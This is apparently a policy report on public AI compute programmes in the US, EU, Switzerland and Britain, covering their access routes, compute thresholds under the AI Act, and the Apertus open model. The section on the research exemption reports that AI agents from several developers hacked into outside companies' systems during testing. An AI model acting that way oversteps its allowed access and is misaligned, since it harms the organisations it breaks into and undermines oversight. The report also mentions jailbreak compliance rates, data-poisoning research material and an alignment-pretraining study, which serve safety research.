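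Users of the Genesis Mission, a programme led by the Energy Department to speed up scientific research with AI, also undergo security vetting. The mission is much larger than NAIRR, with more than $5 billion committed by federal agencies, according to E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research*. The department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of the projects and the national laboratories lead 87, GovCon Wire reports. In its first funding round, 342 organisations can use the mission's shared computing platform, the American Science Cloud, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research*.

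The Genesis Mission's users overlap considerably with NAIRR's, and Bruch reports that the operations centre is meant to support the mission. University researchers may therefore face strict checks for one project and light checks for another.

Vetting helps keep out spies and people under sanctions and makes it harder to steal a model or sensitive data, but it does not reveal what a model can do. A laboratory employee with a clean record could fine-tune an open-weight model on a secure machine and unintentionally make it much better at finding software flaws. The security staff would know who had logged in and that nobody had copied the files without permission, but they would learn about the new ability only if someone tested for it.

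The difference between security and safety matters more for NAIRR because its researchers have to share their results and one of its priorities is creating open-source models. Guarding a model's parameters against theft during training achieves little if the team posts them online afterwards. For these projects, testing the model before release would do more for safety than background checks on the people who trained it.

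### Is it too small?

Nagar and Eaves think NAIRR is probably too small for the annual AI needs of American researchers, even at 5,000 H100s. The shortage would be worse at 1,800. If 400 active projects shared the federal machines with no other users, each would have the equivalent of four or five H100s. The official rules set no upper limit on a request, but the programme can only give out what is available.

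That is enough for many projects. Davies and Vipra's interviews suggested that most researchers need small clusters, and a few chips are useful for teaching, analysing medical images or adapting an existing model. The criticism is more persuasive for groups that want to train their own large models, which NAIRR can rarely support.

The grants are too small for the programme to add any frontier developers for regulators to watch, and most also fall below much lower thresholds. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* mentions an award of 5,000 hours on the Lonestar supercomputer for the work of David Baker, a Nobel laureate known for designing proteins. Even if each hour covered four A100s, the award would allow only about 9 × 10²¹ operations, less than a tenth of the 10²³ threshold that the revoked executive order set for biological models. A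 regulator looking for biological projects on public machines would do better to search the applications by subject than by size.

Fixing the shortage could change this. The task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years, including $750 million on new resources every two years, and wanted the system to be able to train demanding models as well as serve many users. Half of one $750 million round would buy about 9,400 H100-class chips, assuming each costs $40,000 including installation. Together they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about ten months. A project would still need most of the system to reach that total, so the allocation committee would have plenty of warning.

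### Does it depend too much on the companies?

The task force wanted NAIRR partly because it would narrow the gap in computing power between large companies and other researchers, but the pilot relies on some of those companies. They supply chips, cloud credits and access to models, and their representatives help match projects to resources. The programme also offers "deep partnerships", in which researchers work closely with a company on selected projects.

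This dependence makes the supply less reliable. By September 2025 the pilot listed the Nvidia, Amazon and Google clouds as "on pause", and it still did in January 2026. The federal machines are now a steadier source, though they are also eventually shut down, as Summit was.

Donated credits, like vouchers, keep researchers on commercial clouds, where rules for cloud companies would apply. But the government then depends on the company to report how researchers used the computing. On a federally funded machine, NSF could require the operator to keep usage records and share them as a condition of funding. When the commercial clouds paused their participation, the programme lost capacity, but publicly funded operators probably ended up with a larger share of its usage records.

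Dependence on companies is a bigger problem when researchers study the companies themselves. A team that wants to find flaws in an OpenAI model may need credits from OpenAI, which can set the terms of access. NAIRR offers some protection by letting applicants hide their proposals from the companies if they request only government-funded resources. A team could use that option to study an open-weight model on a federal machine, but testing a closed model would still require the developer's cooperation.

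## Europe's AI factories and the AI Act

The European Union wants its public computing programme to create new frontier developers, which NAIRR is too small to do. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), a public-private partnership, buys supercomputers and shares out time on them. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of very large training runs. The Commission enforces this requirement through its AI Office and also sits on EuroHPC's board.

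### Time on public supercomputers

EuroHPC dates from 2018. Its board consists of the Commission, 38 participating states and three private members. EuroHPC JU's slide deck *AI Factories* lists 19 AI factories, which combine a supercomputer with data, training and technical support. Another 13 sites, called antennas, mainly give users remote access to a factory elsewhere. The largest factories have about 25,000 advanced AI chips.

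EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* lists three routes for companies to apply for computing time, and science has a separate route. EuroHPC measures allocations in hours on one graphics chip.

| Route | Meant for | Allocation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small firms, startups and beginners | Small amounts for testing | Within 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Small firms and startups used to supercomputers | Up to 50,000 chip-hours over at most three months | Within 4 working days |
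| Large Scale | Companies with large models or applications | More than 50,000 chip-hours over at most a year | After an evaluation, with two cut-off dates a month |
| AI for Science | Researchers, public bodies and joint EU projects | A fixed amount for a year | After about a month of peer review |

The industrial routes can use up to 30 per cent of EuroHPC's share of the machines and are free for small AI firms, according to slides from the ADR Association (2025), an industry group.

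The quicker routes leave little time for questions about risk. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access* describes a check of eligibility and technical fit, and EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* promises a decision in less than a week. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Factories* states that, in return for computing time, users generally agree to acknowledge EuroHPC in publications, take part in events about their results and submit a final report. It does not list testing a model for dangerous abilities as a condition.

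Most of these grants are small. At 40 per cent of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the largest Fast Lane grant provides about 7 × 10²² operations. The AI Act treats a model as a serious risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and a project would need 140 such grants, or 800 H100s for a year, to reach that threshold. JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany equivalent to about 24,000 H100s, could reach it in 12 days if one project had the whole machine.

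### The gigafactory plan

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) created the legal basis for the next step, AI gigafactories, which are much larger than the AI factories and are meant to train and run very large models. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) invite bids for four medium sites, each with at least 75,000 H100 equivalents, and three large ones with at least 100,000. EuroHPC expects each site to cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion.

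The EU will contribute up to 17 per cent of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and participating states must at least match that. A consortium of companies pays for the rest, runs the site and sells the remaining capacity. The regulation would have allowed EuroHPC to own part of each machine, but under the tender it will buy computing time for five years instead. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes this as "public money as guaranteed demand". Buying time also means that EuroHPC will need a contract to get usage records that it could have kept itself as a part-owner.

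No consortium has won a gigafactory contract yet. EuroHPC opened the call on 30 July 2026. In October it moved the deadline to 3 December because it had received no offers, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). It later gave bidders for the medium sites until 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures, as EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains. The December deadline still applied to the large sites.

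At least one group, made up of Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton, has said it will bid for a Nordic-Baltic site (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). In early December there was no public report of how many bids EuroHPC had received for the large sites.

After signing a contract, a consortium has up to 18 months to open a smaller first phase, which for a large site means at least 40,000 H100 equivalents. A site contracted in mid-2027 could therefore open at the end of 2028. The expansion to 100,000 depends on money from the EU's next long-term budget, and the consortium then has up to a year to complete it.

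### What 100,000 chips could train

The formula for training time gives the following result for a full-size large gigafactory at 40 per cent utilisation:

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

| Machine | H100-class chips | Time to 10²⁵ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research cluster | 5,000 | 58 days | 19 months |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 12 days | 4 months |
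| Large gigafactory, first phase | 40,000 | 7 days | 10 weeks |
| Large gigafactory, full size | 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

A large gigafactory at full size could therefore pass California's threshold in a month, and all seven planned sites together could pass it about 75 times a year if they did nothing else.

The publicly funded share alone may be enough. If the EU and the participating states each pay 17 per cent and get a matching share of the time, they will control the equivalent of 34,000 chips, which could complete 10²⁶ operations in about 12 weeks. This estimate is rough because the hours they get will depend on the price in the winning bid. The tender also asks operators to try to provide a single block of chips when a public project needs to train a very large model.

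Training such models is part of the purpose. The regulation lets EuroHPC give free computing time to projects that develop "open-frontier AI models", chosen through an EU-wide competition. The winners must make their models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses. The EU is trying to add developers who can do highly capable work, which is the effect described in the second step of the argument against public compute. A gigafactory also adds a commercial provider, since most of its capacity will go to paying customers.

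A European project with this much compute could still be some way behind the leading companies. If the largest runs grew to 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, as Belfield expected, a gigafactory would need about 160 years to match one. EuroHPC's slides mention models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model trained on 20 trillion tokens, using 100 trillion parameters for each, would take 1.2 × 10²⁸ operations, or more than nine years on the full machine. But a gigafactory could matter for safety without matching the largest run, because with good methods it could reproduce many of today's leading models.

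### When a developer must notify the Commission

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm in the EU, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Unless the developer rebuts this presumption, it must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and must include its compute estimate and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The duty to give notice in advance, which SB 53 lacks, is especially useful for a gigafactory. A run there could pass 10²⁵ operations in three days and end before the two-week deadline for a notice sent afterwards, but a developer that books the whole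 machine for a month knows beforehand that it will pass the threshold.

Under the AI Act, the provider of a model, meaning the person or body responsible for it, can be a public authority, and the model can be free. A public university that puts a model on the European market therefore has the same basic status as a company. SB 53 leaves open whether public bodies are treated this way.

The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk, based on criteria such as its capabilities or number of users. This lets the EU deal with capable models that fall below the threshold as training methods improve, provided that someone tells the Commission about them. The number of models above the threshold could also become hard to manage. In April 2025, when there were about 30, Kumar and Manning forecast that there would be between 103 and 306 by the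 end of 2028.

Whether the Act applies depends on where a model is sold or used, not where it was trained. EuroHPC's science route accepts researchers from some countries outside the EU, such as Tunisia and Turkey. If they trained a model on a European supercomputer and offered it only in their own countries, the Act would not normally apply. It could apply later if a company built the model into a product for the European market, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

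### Who is responsible for a modified model

Many users of public computers will adapt an existing model instead of training their own. Under the Commission's guidelines, they are generally presumed to become the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission expected few modifications to reach this level (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). For those that do, the new provider's duties cover only the modification (Orrick, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models*, 2025).

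Developers often keep their training compute private, so the guidelines also set fixed thresholds of a third of 10²⁵ operations for modifying a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ for modifying other general-purpose models. A single Fast Lane grant of 7 × 10²² operations exceeds the lower threshold, but reaching the higher one would take about 46 such grants. A startup could therefore become the provider of a small model by modifying it, but use the same amount of compute to modify a much more capable model without becoming its provider.

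The one-third test is a reasonable measure of how much of a model is new, but not of how dangerous the changes are. Removing a model's safety training takes far less than a third of the compute originally used to train it. The test is only an indication, and the Commission could treat a smaller change as significant, but it would first have to find out about the change.

### The research exemption

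The AI Act has two exemptions for research. The first covers models developed and used only for scientific research. The second covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions.

Suppose a university trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations on a gigafactory and uses it only for its own experiments. It can probably rely on the first exemption and need not notify the Commission, even though the run used twice the threshold. If the university later posts the parameters online, it will probably lose the exemption, because the Act's preamble lists direct downloads among the ways to put a model on the market. The Act's definition also requires a commercial activity, and the university could argue that a free release for other researchers is not one. That argument would be harder to make for projects that get free gigafactory time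 to build open models, since businesses are among the intended users.

The second exemption is at the centre of a dispute about the largest AI companies. In October 2026 the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The office had decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were not enough. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed a similar incident, in which a Gemini model got into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test.

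Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. If a model was still in testing, its developer can point to the exemption. But the duty to notify the Commission about a model expected to pass the threshold suggests that at least some of the Act applies before release. The Commission could also argue that an agent inside another company's systems is operating in the real world. That argument is uncertain, because the Act's rules on real-world testing are about planned trials, and none of these companies planned for its agent to break into a real business.

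If the exemption covers everything before release, a team could run a powerful unreleased agent for months on a public computer such as a gigafactory, and the AI Office would have little power to intervene.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a startup or university with a turnover below €500 million is therefore €15 million. In early December the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and could open formal investigations that month, according to Stanciuc (2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

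### Do EuroHPC's records reach the AI Office?

EuroHPC will often know about a large public project before training starts, because the developer has to apply for computing time. Gigafactory operators will also have to screen their users. The tender applies this duty to the whole site, including any chips that a large cloud company rents there and resells to its own customers. This is a broader identity check than American cloud companies currently have to make.

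The screening is meant to protect the EU's security and independence. Each site will have a public governance body, with members from the Commission and the states that fund the site. The body's approval is required for access agreements with organisations from outside the EU if the agreements raise security concerns, and it will monitor what types of users the site has. A foreign company with an ordinary model could therefore get more attention than a European startup whose model might help someone make a biological weapon.

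Operators must also send EuroHPC's board an audit report and data on the use of the EU's computing time by 31 January each year. The data cover the previous financial year, so the board might not receive information on a 29-day run that began in February until 11 months after it started. The data need not include time that operators sell to commercial customers.

None of these records appears to have a formal route to the AI Office. Neither the regulation's article on gigafactories nor the tender's rules on governance and screening require an operator to tell the office about a large training run. The closest thing to a link is in EuroHPC's slides, which list "Collaboration with AI Office" among its activities without details. The AI Act does not fill the gap, because its main powers to demand information about a model apply to the model's provider, not the data centre where the provider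 trained it.

The Commission could still pass information from one side to the other, since it sits on EuroHPC's board and every gigafactory's governance body. But its representatives may see only yearly totals and types of users, which would not reveal that a particular developer had failed to send a notification.

EuroHPC could close much of this gap through its application forms. Davies and Vipra recommend that public programmes consider attaching conditions to their compute. For any project that requests about seven million H100-hours, enough for 10²⁵ operations, EuroHPC could ask whether the applicant has notified the Commission and send the answer to the AI Office. This would not help with projects that are exempt or that modify an existing model with much less compute.

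The AI Office would also need its own computing power to test the models it learns of. *Compute for Good*, a proposal for using Europe's public supercomputers, recommended giving the office a compute fund for evaluating frontier systems.

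## Apertus: an open model trained on a Swiss public supercomputer

The gigafactories are still plans, but two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, have already trained a large language model from scratch on a public supercomputer in Europe. They built the model, Apertus, with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it on 2 September 2025 with a joint press release, *Apertus* (2025). They put almost everything about the model online, but no AI law required them to tell an authority before training it.

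### The training run

The *Apertus* technical report (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team trained each on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 40 per cent of it in languages other than English. They used only openly available data and left out websites whose owners had blocked AI crawlers, even if the block came after the text was collected.

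The team used Alps, a supercomputer in Lugano with 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, which are roughly as fast as H100s for this work. They trained the larger model on 2,048 chips at first and later on 4,096. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026), the supercomputing centre's own account, reports that the main run took roughly three months and more than 6 million chip-hours. That is as much computing time as 120 of EuroHPC's largest Fast Lane grants, and would cost about $34 million at the rental price used earlier. A grant from the centre, CSCS, covered the chip-hours.

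### Checking the compute by hand

For the larger model, the rule of thumb for training compute gives:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰ parameters) × (1.5 × 10¹³ tokens) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is 63 per cent of 10²⁵, the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The developers' own figure is higher, at 6.74 × 10²⁴ or 67 per cent, mainly because they also counted attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. Both figures are about a fifteenth of SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶.

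At the H100's peak speed, 6 million chip-hours would allow about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so the run achieved about 32 per cent of the peak. Egan and Heim's conversion from chip-hours would therefore have worked fairly well here. Assuming 30 to 40 per cent of the peak, it gives between 6.4 and 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

Alps could have trained a larger model. If all its chips had run as fast as those that trained Apertus, it would have performed 10²⁵ operations in about 33 days and 10²⁶ in eleven months.

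### What outsiders can inspect

The team published the final weights (the model's trained parameters), saved versions from many stages of training, the code, the scripts for preparing the data, the evaluation software and the training logs. The OSAI Index, which assesses the openness of AI models item by item, lists the weights, training code and data documentation as available.

In one experiment, the team planted passages from Project Gutenberg books in the training data, some of them up to 128 times, and later tested whether the models could recite them. The models recited only 22 of the 10,672 passages nearly word for word, because the training method skipped about 2 per cent of tokens to prevent memorisation. All 22 came from well-known works such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible, and the team traced the recitation to other copies of those works in the training data. Small differences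 in layout made the method skip different tokens in each copy, so the models could learn the whole passage. Someone studying a closed model could have noticed the recitation, but would have had trouble finding the cause without the training data.

A company that sells a closed model of the same size in the European Union has to reveal much less.

| Information | Apertus | Closed model of similar size under the AI Act |
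|---|---|---|
| Training data | Sources and preparation scripts are public | Company publishes a summary |
| Training compute | Figure and calculation are public | AI Office can request the figure |
| Training method | Code and technical report are public | AI Office can request a description |
| Weights | Public, including earlier versions | No duty to share |
| Evaluation results | Public | AI Office can request them, but the company has no general duty to test for dangerous abilities |

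The company must also have a copyright policy and give some documentation to businesses that build on its model. SB 53 would not require a transparency report for a model this small. The AI Act exempts most open-source models below 10²⁵ operations from the documentation duties, so the Apertus team published most of this material by choice.

### Safety tests before release

The developers ran standard tests for social bias, toxic language and compliance with harmful requests. On HarmBench, which tests the last of these, the larger model complied with 10 per cent of direct requests and 36 per cent of requests that used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

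The developers also tested by hand for dangerous answers about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and for medical disinformation, claims about private people and propaganda in less common languages. They found room for improvement but nothing they thought justified a delay. One benchmark covered 12 languages, whereas the models' chat training covered 149, and the developers acknowledge that their safety tests did not reach every language.

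Hernández-Cano and colleagues chose not to work on resistance to jailbreaks, because anyone with the weights can undo safety training. They think whoever deploys Apertus should add protective filters. This is reasonable for a newspaper or a hospital, but a malicious user would not add any.

The developers also relied on filtering the training data to respect opt-outs and remove toxic text and personal information. These filters do not target technical knowledge about weapons or hacking, which would matter more for the most serious misuse.

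### How capable was it?

Apertus performed worse than the best open-weight models of its time. The table gives the developers' results, in per cent, for the chat version of the larger model and three other models.

| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA) | 30.6 | 35.0 | 59.6 | 46.9 |
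| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Programming, within ten attempts (HumanEval) | 73.0 | 69.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| Cultural knowledge, average of five tests | 61.5 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 66.8 |
| Harmful requests answered (HarmBench; lower is better) | 31.9 | 22.5 | 38.8 | 10.6 |

The science test has four options per question, so guessing scores 25 per cent. Apertus did better on languages and culture. It had the highest cultural score of any fully open model in the comparison, and it translated Romansh, a Swiss minority language, better than Llama 3.3 did. (OLMo 2 is also fully open, while Llama and Qwen publish their weights but not their training data.)

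Llama 3.3 has the same number of parameters, and Meta says it also trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens. Training the two models therefore took roughly the same amount of compute, yet Llama scored nearly twice as high on mathematics and advanced science. One likely reason is that the Apertus team had not yet used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The team also suspects that its learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters, was too low. An authority that knew only the number of operations used in training could not have predicted this difference in scores.

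### Who knew about the run before it ended

The team shared most details of its work after training. Coles and colleagues write that the campaign began in early 2025. In July, EPFL's *A language model built for the public good* announced a model for late summer, and the team released the weights, code and technical report in September. The AI Act did not require a notice because the run was too small. The run would also have been hard to detect from outside, since 4,096 chips at the team's estimate of 560 watts each draw only about 2.3 megawatts.

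CSCS, by contrast, knew a lot about the run. It granted the computing time, set aside part of Alps, wrote some of the software and displayed the training progress on screens around its offices. It could have stopped the run by taking back the chips. But it was one of the three institutions that released the model, so it was not an independent overseer. It monitored the run to catch slow training and hardware faults.

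Despite that monitoring, users early on launched large-scale web crawling from the centre's network, partly to check which sites had opted out of AI training. The traffic looked like an attack to outside internet providers. CSCS then updated its procedures and monitoring, and Coles and colleagues concluded that shared supercomputers need explicit policies on such use. A centre that can miss this on its largest AI project could more easily miss a harmful use that raises no alarm elsewhere.

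The developers could easily have notified an authority before the run. Their compute estimate needs only the model's dimensions and the number of tokens, and they had to choose both before they started. But the notice would have gone out of date, because the team first planned a phase of 9 trillion tokens, or about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and then extended it, which raised the final total by two thirds. A larger run could cross a threshold this way after its developer had correctly reported that it would stay below, so any system of advance notice would need updates when plans change.

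### No way to recall the weights

A developer can publish a better version of a model but cannot make people delete weights they have already downloaded. The Apertus team faces this problem with personal data. The first version's use policy, quoted in the Open Source Initiative forum thread *Apertus*, says the developers provide a file for filtering out personal data that people have asked them to remove. It advises users to download and apply the file every six months. For the newer Apertus 1.5, Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B* says no such filter is currently available and advises users to download new weights every six months instead. Users who ignore this advice keep the old model, and the same would happen if the developers discovered a dangerous ability in it and advised users to replace it.

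Users must share an email address and username and accept an acceptable use policy to download Apertus 1.5. This check gives the developers a list of people to warn, but it is much weaker than the identity checks that Egan and Heim proposed for large cloud customers. The licence also lets anyone pass the model on, so later users may not be on the list.

### Is the openness worth the loss of control?

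Supporters of open public models argue that they make safety research possible outside the companies. The memorisation experiment supports this, because it required access to the training data. Researchers can also use the saved versions to find when a behaviour appeared during training. The team also released a set of planted texts for research on data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model through its training data. The value of this work depends on how well its results carry over to stronger models. Findings about memorisation may carry over well, but findings about deception may not, because Apertus is a weak model.

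Releasing the weights of the first Apertus probably added little danger, because someone who wanted help with a cyberattack could already download Llama 3.3 or Qwen2.5, which were both much better at programming. Critics of open weights point out that a release is irreversible and that the developer can no longer enforce its rules on how the model is used. Their objection would be far stronger against a public model more capable than anything else available for download.

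A project could publish its data, code and training records, which provide most of the research benefits, and give only vetted researchers access to the weights, which pose most of the immediate risk. Anyone else would then need about $34 million of computing time to reproduce the model, which would stop most misusers but not a government or a large company. Restricting the weights would also exclude many of the users for whom the Swiss team built Apertus. ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026) describe a cantonal government that uses it to translate sensitive documents without a commercial provider, and a newsroom in Basel that runs its own copy.

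Publishing the training recipe also lets others train models with less computing power. In a test with 3-billion-parameter models, the team's recipe needed 30 to 40 per cent fewer tokens than a standard one to reach the same training loss.

### Apertus 1.5 and what comes next

The developers released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. It can process images and audio, and can optionally reason before answering. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report better results than the first version's on nearly every benchmark, but say that fully open models still trail open-weight ones. Manual testing before release now includes offensive cybersecurity.

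Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026, but that weaknesses on key tasks still made it less competitive. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says Apertus is not meant to compete with companies' frontier models.

For version 1.5, the team trained the 70-billion-parameter model on another 2 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, this brings the total to about 7.1 × 10²⁴ operations, not counting reinforcement learning. Training compute is cumulative under the AI Act, so three or four more updates of that size would take the model past 10²⁵. A larger new model could pass that threshold without any updates. Public AI, which offers Apertus internationally, expects Apertus 2 in "months, not years" (*With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026). If the team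 plans to exceed 10²⁵ operations and offer the model in the EU, it will have to notify the Commission before publishing anything about the finished model.

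## Britain's AI Research Resource and compute for safety testing

The Swiss supercomputing centre helped release the model whose training it was monitoring. In Britain, a separate government body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tests AI models. The government has promised AISI computing time through its public compute programme, the AI Research Resource (AIRR), so one of the programme's users is also an overseer.

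AIRR has been linked to safety from the start. Ministers announced £300 million for its first phase on the opening day of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, according to *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder. UKRI handles most AIRR applications.

### The machines and the 2030 target

The government's guide, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, describes the first two machines. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, the type used to train Apertus. Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel graphics chips. *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (Olson, 2026) reports that Isambard-AI cost £225 million and fits in a room half the size of a tennis court. At 40 per cent of its peak speed, the whole machine would take about 53 days to perform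 10²⁵ operations and 17 months to perform 10²⁶.

Cambridge launched a third machine, Zenith, in June 2026. It cost £36 million and uses AMD chips, but its exact specifications were not public at launch, according to BeBeez (2026). The programme's official page, *AI Research Resource*, now lists time on Isambard-AI and Zenith but not Dawn, although the University of Cambridge's *Dawn* still describes Dawn as part of the programme.

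The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), from the science ministry DSIT, sets a target of 420 "AI exaFLOPS" by 2030, up from 21 in 2025. One exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations a second. Isambard-AI accounts for nearly all of the 21, or almost 3.9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per GH200 chip. That is about four times the H100 speed used earlier, so the official figure presumably counts faster, less precise arithmetic. By the same measure, the 2030 target equals about 109,000 GH200 chips, or roughly one large European gigafactory.

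By late 2026 the programme had barely begun to expand. An unofficial tracker, *UK public-sector AI compute*, lists 22 AI exaFLOPS, including one from Dawn but excluding Zenith. The government said Zenith would increase the Cambridge centre's computing power sixfold, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026). If Dawn provided most of the centre's earlier capacity, the programme now has about 27 AI exaFLOPS, or 6 per cent of the target.

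DSIT always planned to spend most of the money later, with investment passing £300 million a year in 2029. It also wants to buy time on commercial clouds, and the government published a first call for cloud access in July 2026, according to the change log of *AI Research Resource* (2026). Isambard-AI's creators are seeking funding for a larger successor.

Even a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource would leave most British AI computing in private hands. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports an estimate by the consultancy Technopolis that British users need 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year. Isambard-AI can supply about 48 million, less than 0.2 per cent of that. Technopolis also estimates that national programmes meet 15 per cent of demand for advanced compute. The two percentages cannot both be shares of chip-hours, and the 15 per cent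 may be too high because the underlying survey probably reached too many users of national machines.

### Who gets time on the machines

The general routes are open to organisations based in the UK. The work must take place there and aim to benefit the country. The table converts chip-hours into operations by assuming each chip runs at 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed. Zenith's newer chips would perform more operations per hour.

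| Route | Meant for | Chip-hours | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | First-time users and tests, from businesses, charities and research bodies | 10,000 over three months | 1.4 × 10²² |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium businesses developing AI products | 20,000 over three months | 2.9 × 10²² |
| AI open access call (closed July 2026) | Larger projects from universities, companies and public bodies | 50,000 to 1.4 million over 6 or 12 months | Up to 2 × 10²⁴ |
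| Sovereign AI | Start-ups backed by a government venture fund | Up to 1 million | Up to 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| AISI | AISI's own work and projects it supports | No published figure | Unknown |

Even the largest of these grants with a published limit provides only a fifth of the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

The *AI open access call* from UKRI explains how UKRI chose the larger projects. UKRI first checked that each applicant was eligible. Each applicant then reviewed up to five other applicants' proposals, and UKRI disqualified anyone who didn't. UKRI sorted the proposals into three tiers and could use a partial lottery to choose among those that were good enough. It made the final decision with the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which now oversees the programme.

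Applicants name everyone who will use the machine, and UKRI requires businesses on the Gateway route to have a company registration number. In the open access call, companies also had to list their project costs and previous subsidies, because the value of the free compute could cover only part of those costs. For a small firm, the limit was 70 per cent for early research and 45 per cent for developing a product. These rules exist to control subsidies, but they also make it harder for a shell company with no staff or money to get a large grant.

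The security checks are less clear. The application form includes questions about "trusted research and innovation", the British term for protecting research from theft and hostile use, but assessors do not score the answers. UKRI does not say in the call who checks them or what would disqualify a project. It also does not mention export controls, although British law on sending sensitive technology abroad still applies to researchers.

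One of the four scoring criteria covers responsible research and how a team will manage any ethical concerns, so reviewers have grounds to mark down a dangerous project. But the reviewers are other applicants, who may be experts in fusion or materials and still know little about the harm an AI model could help someone do. NAIRR's published criteria include no equivalent criterion on responsible research.

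This matters most for biology, one of the call's priority areas. About 70,000 chip-hours would exceed the revoked American threshold of 10²³ operations for biological models, and many of the call's grants could be larger than that. UKRI asks for chip-hours rather than operations, and sets no lower reporting threshold for biological data.

### AISI's share

DSIT promised AISI dedicated computing time for evaluating models, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and analysing the risks of frontier AI. AISI decides how to use this time, so it does not have to compete with fusion scientists in peer review.

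The government does not appear to have published the size of AISI's share. An older description of the institute, reposted by GrantForward, mentions priority access to more than £1.5 billion of compute. That figure was the value of the national programmes, including a planned supercomputer far larger than Isambard-AI, so it is little help in working out how many hours AISI gets.

A guaranteed share of computing time matters more now that the machines are filling up. Salmon describes a government-commissioned evaluation by London Economics, which counted 414 projects from 43 universities. London Economics found that capacity was sufficient during the period it studied, but saw signs that capacity was starting to limit demand, particularly as the Sovereign AI fund gave computing time to start-ups. UKRI and the department can also pause ordinary projects to make room for urgent national work.

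AISI's share can also help independent safety researchers. The open access call favoured AI for scientific discovery, biology, fusion, materials, medicine and quantum technology. A safety project might fit under AI for scientific discovery, which includes new algorithms, but safety was not itself a priority. AISI can give such a project computing time even if it won't speed up science.

### Two safety studies on Isambard-AI

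Geodesic Research, a group in Cambridge, used time on Isambard-AI to test whether AI models misbehave partly because their training data contains so many stories about AI misbehaving. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one version and well for the other.

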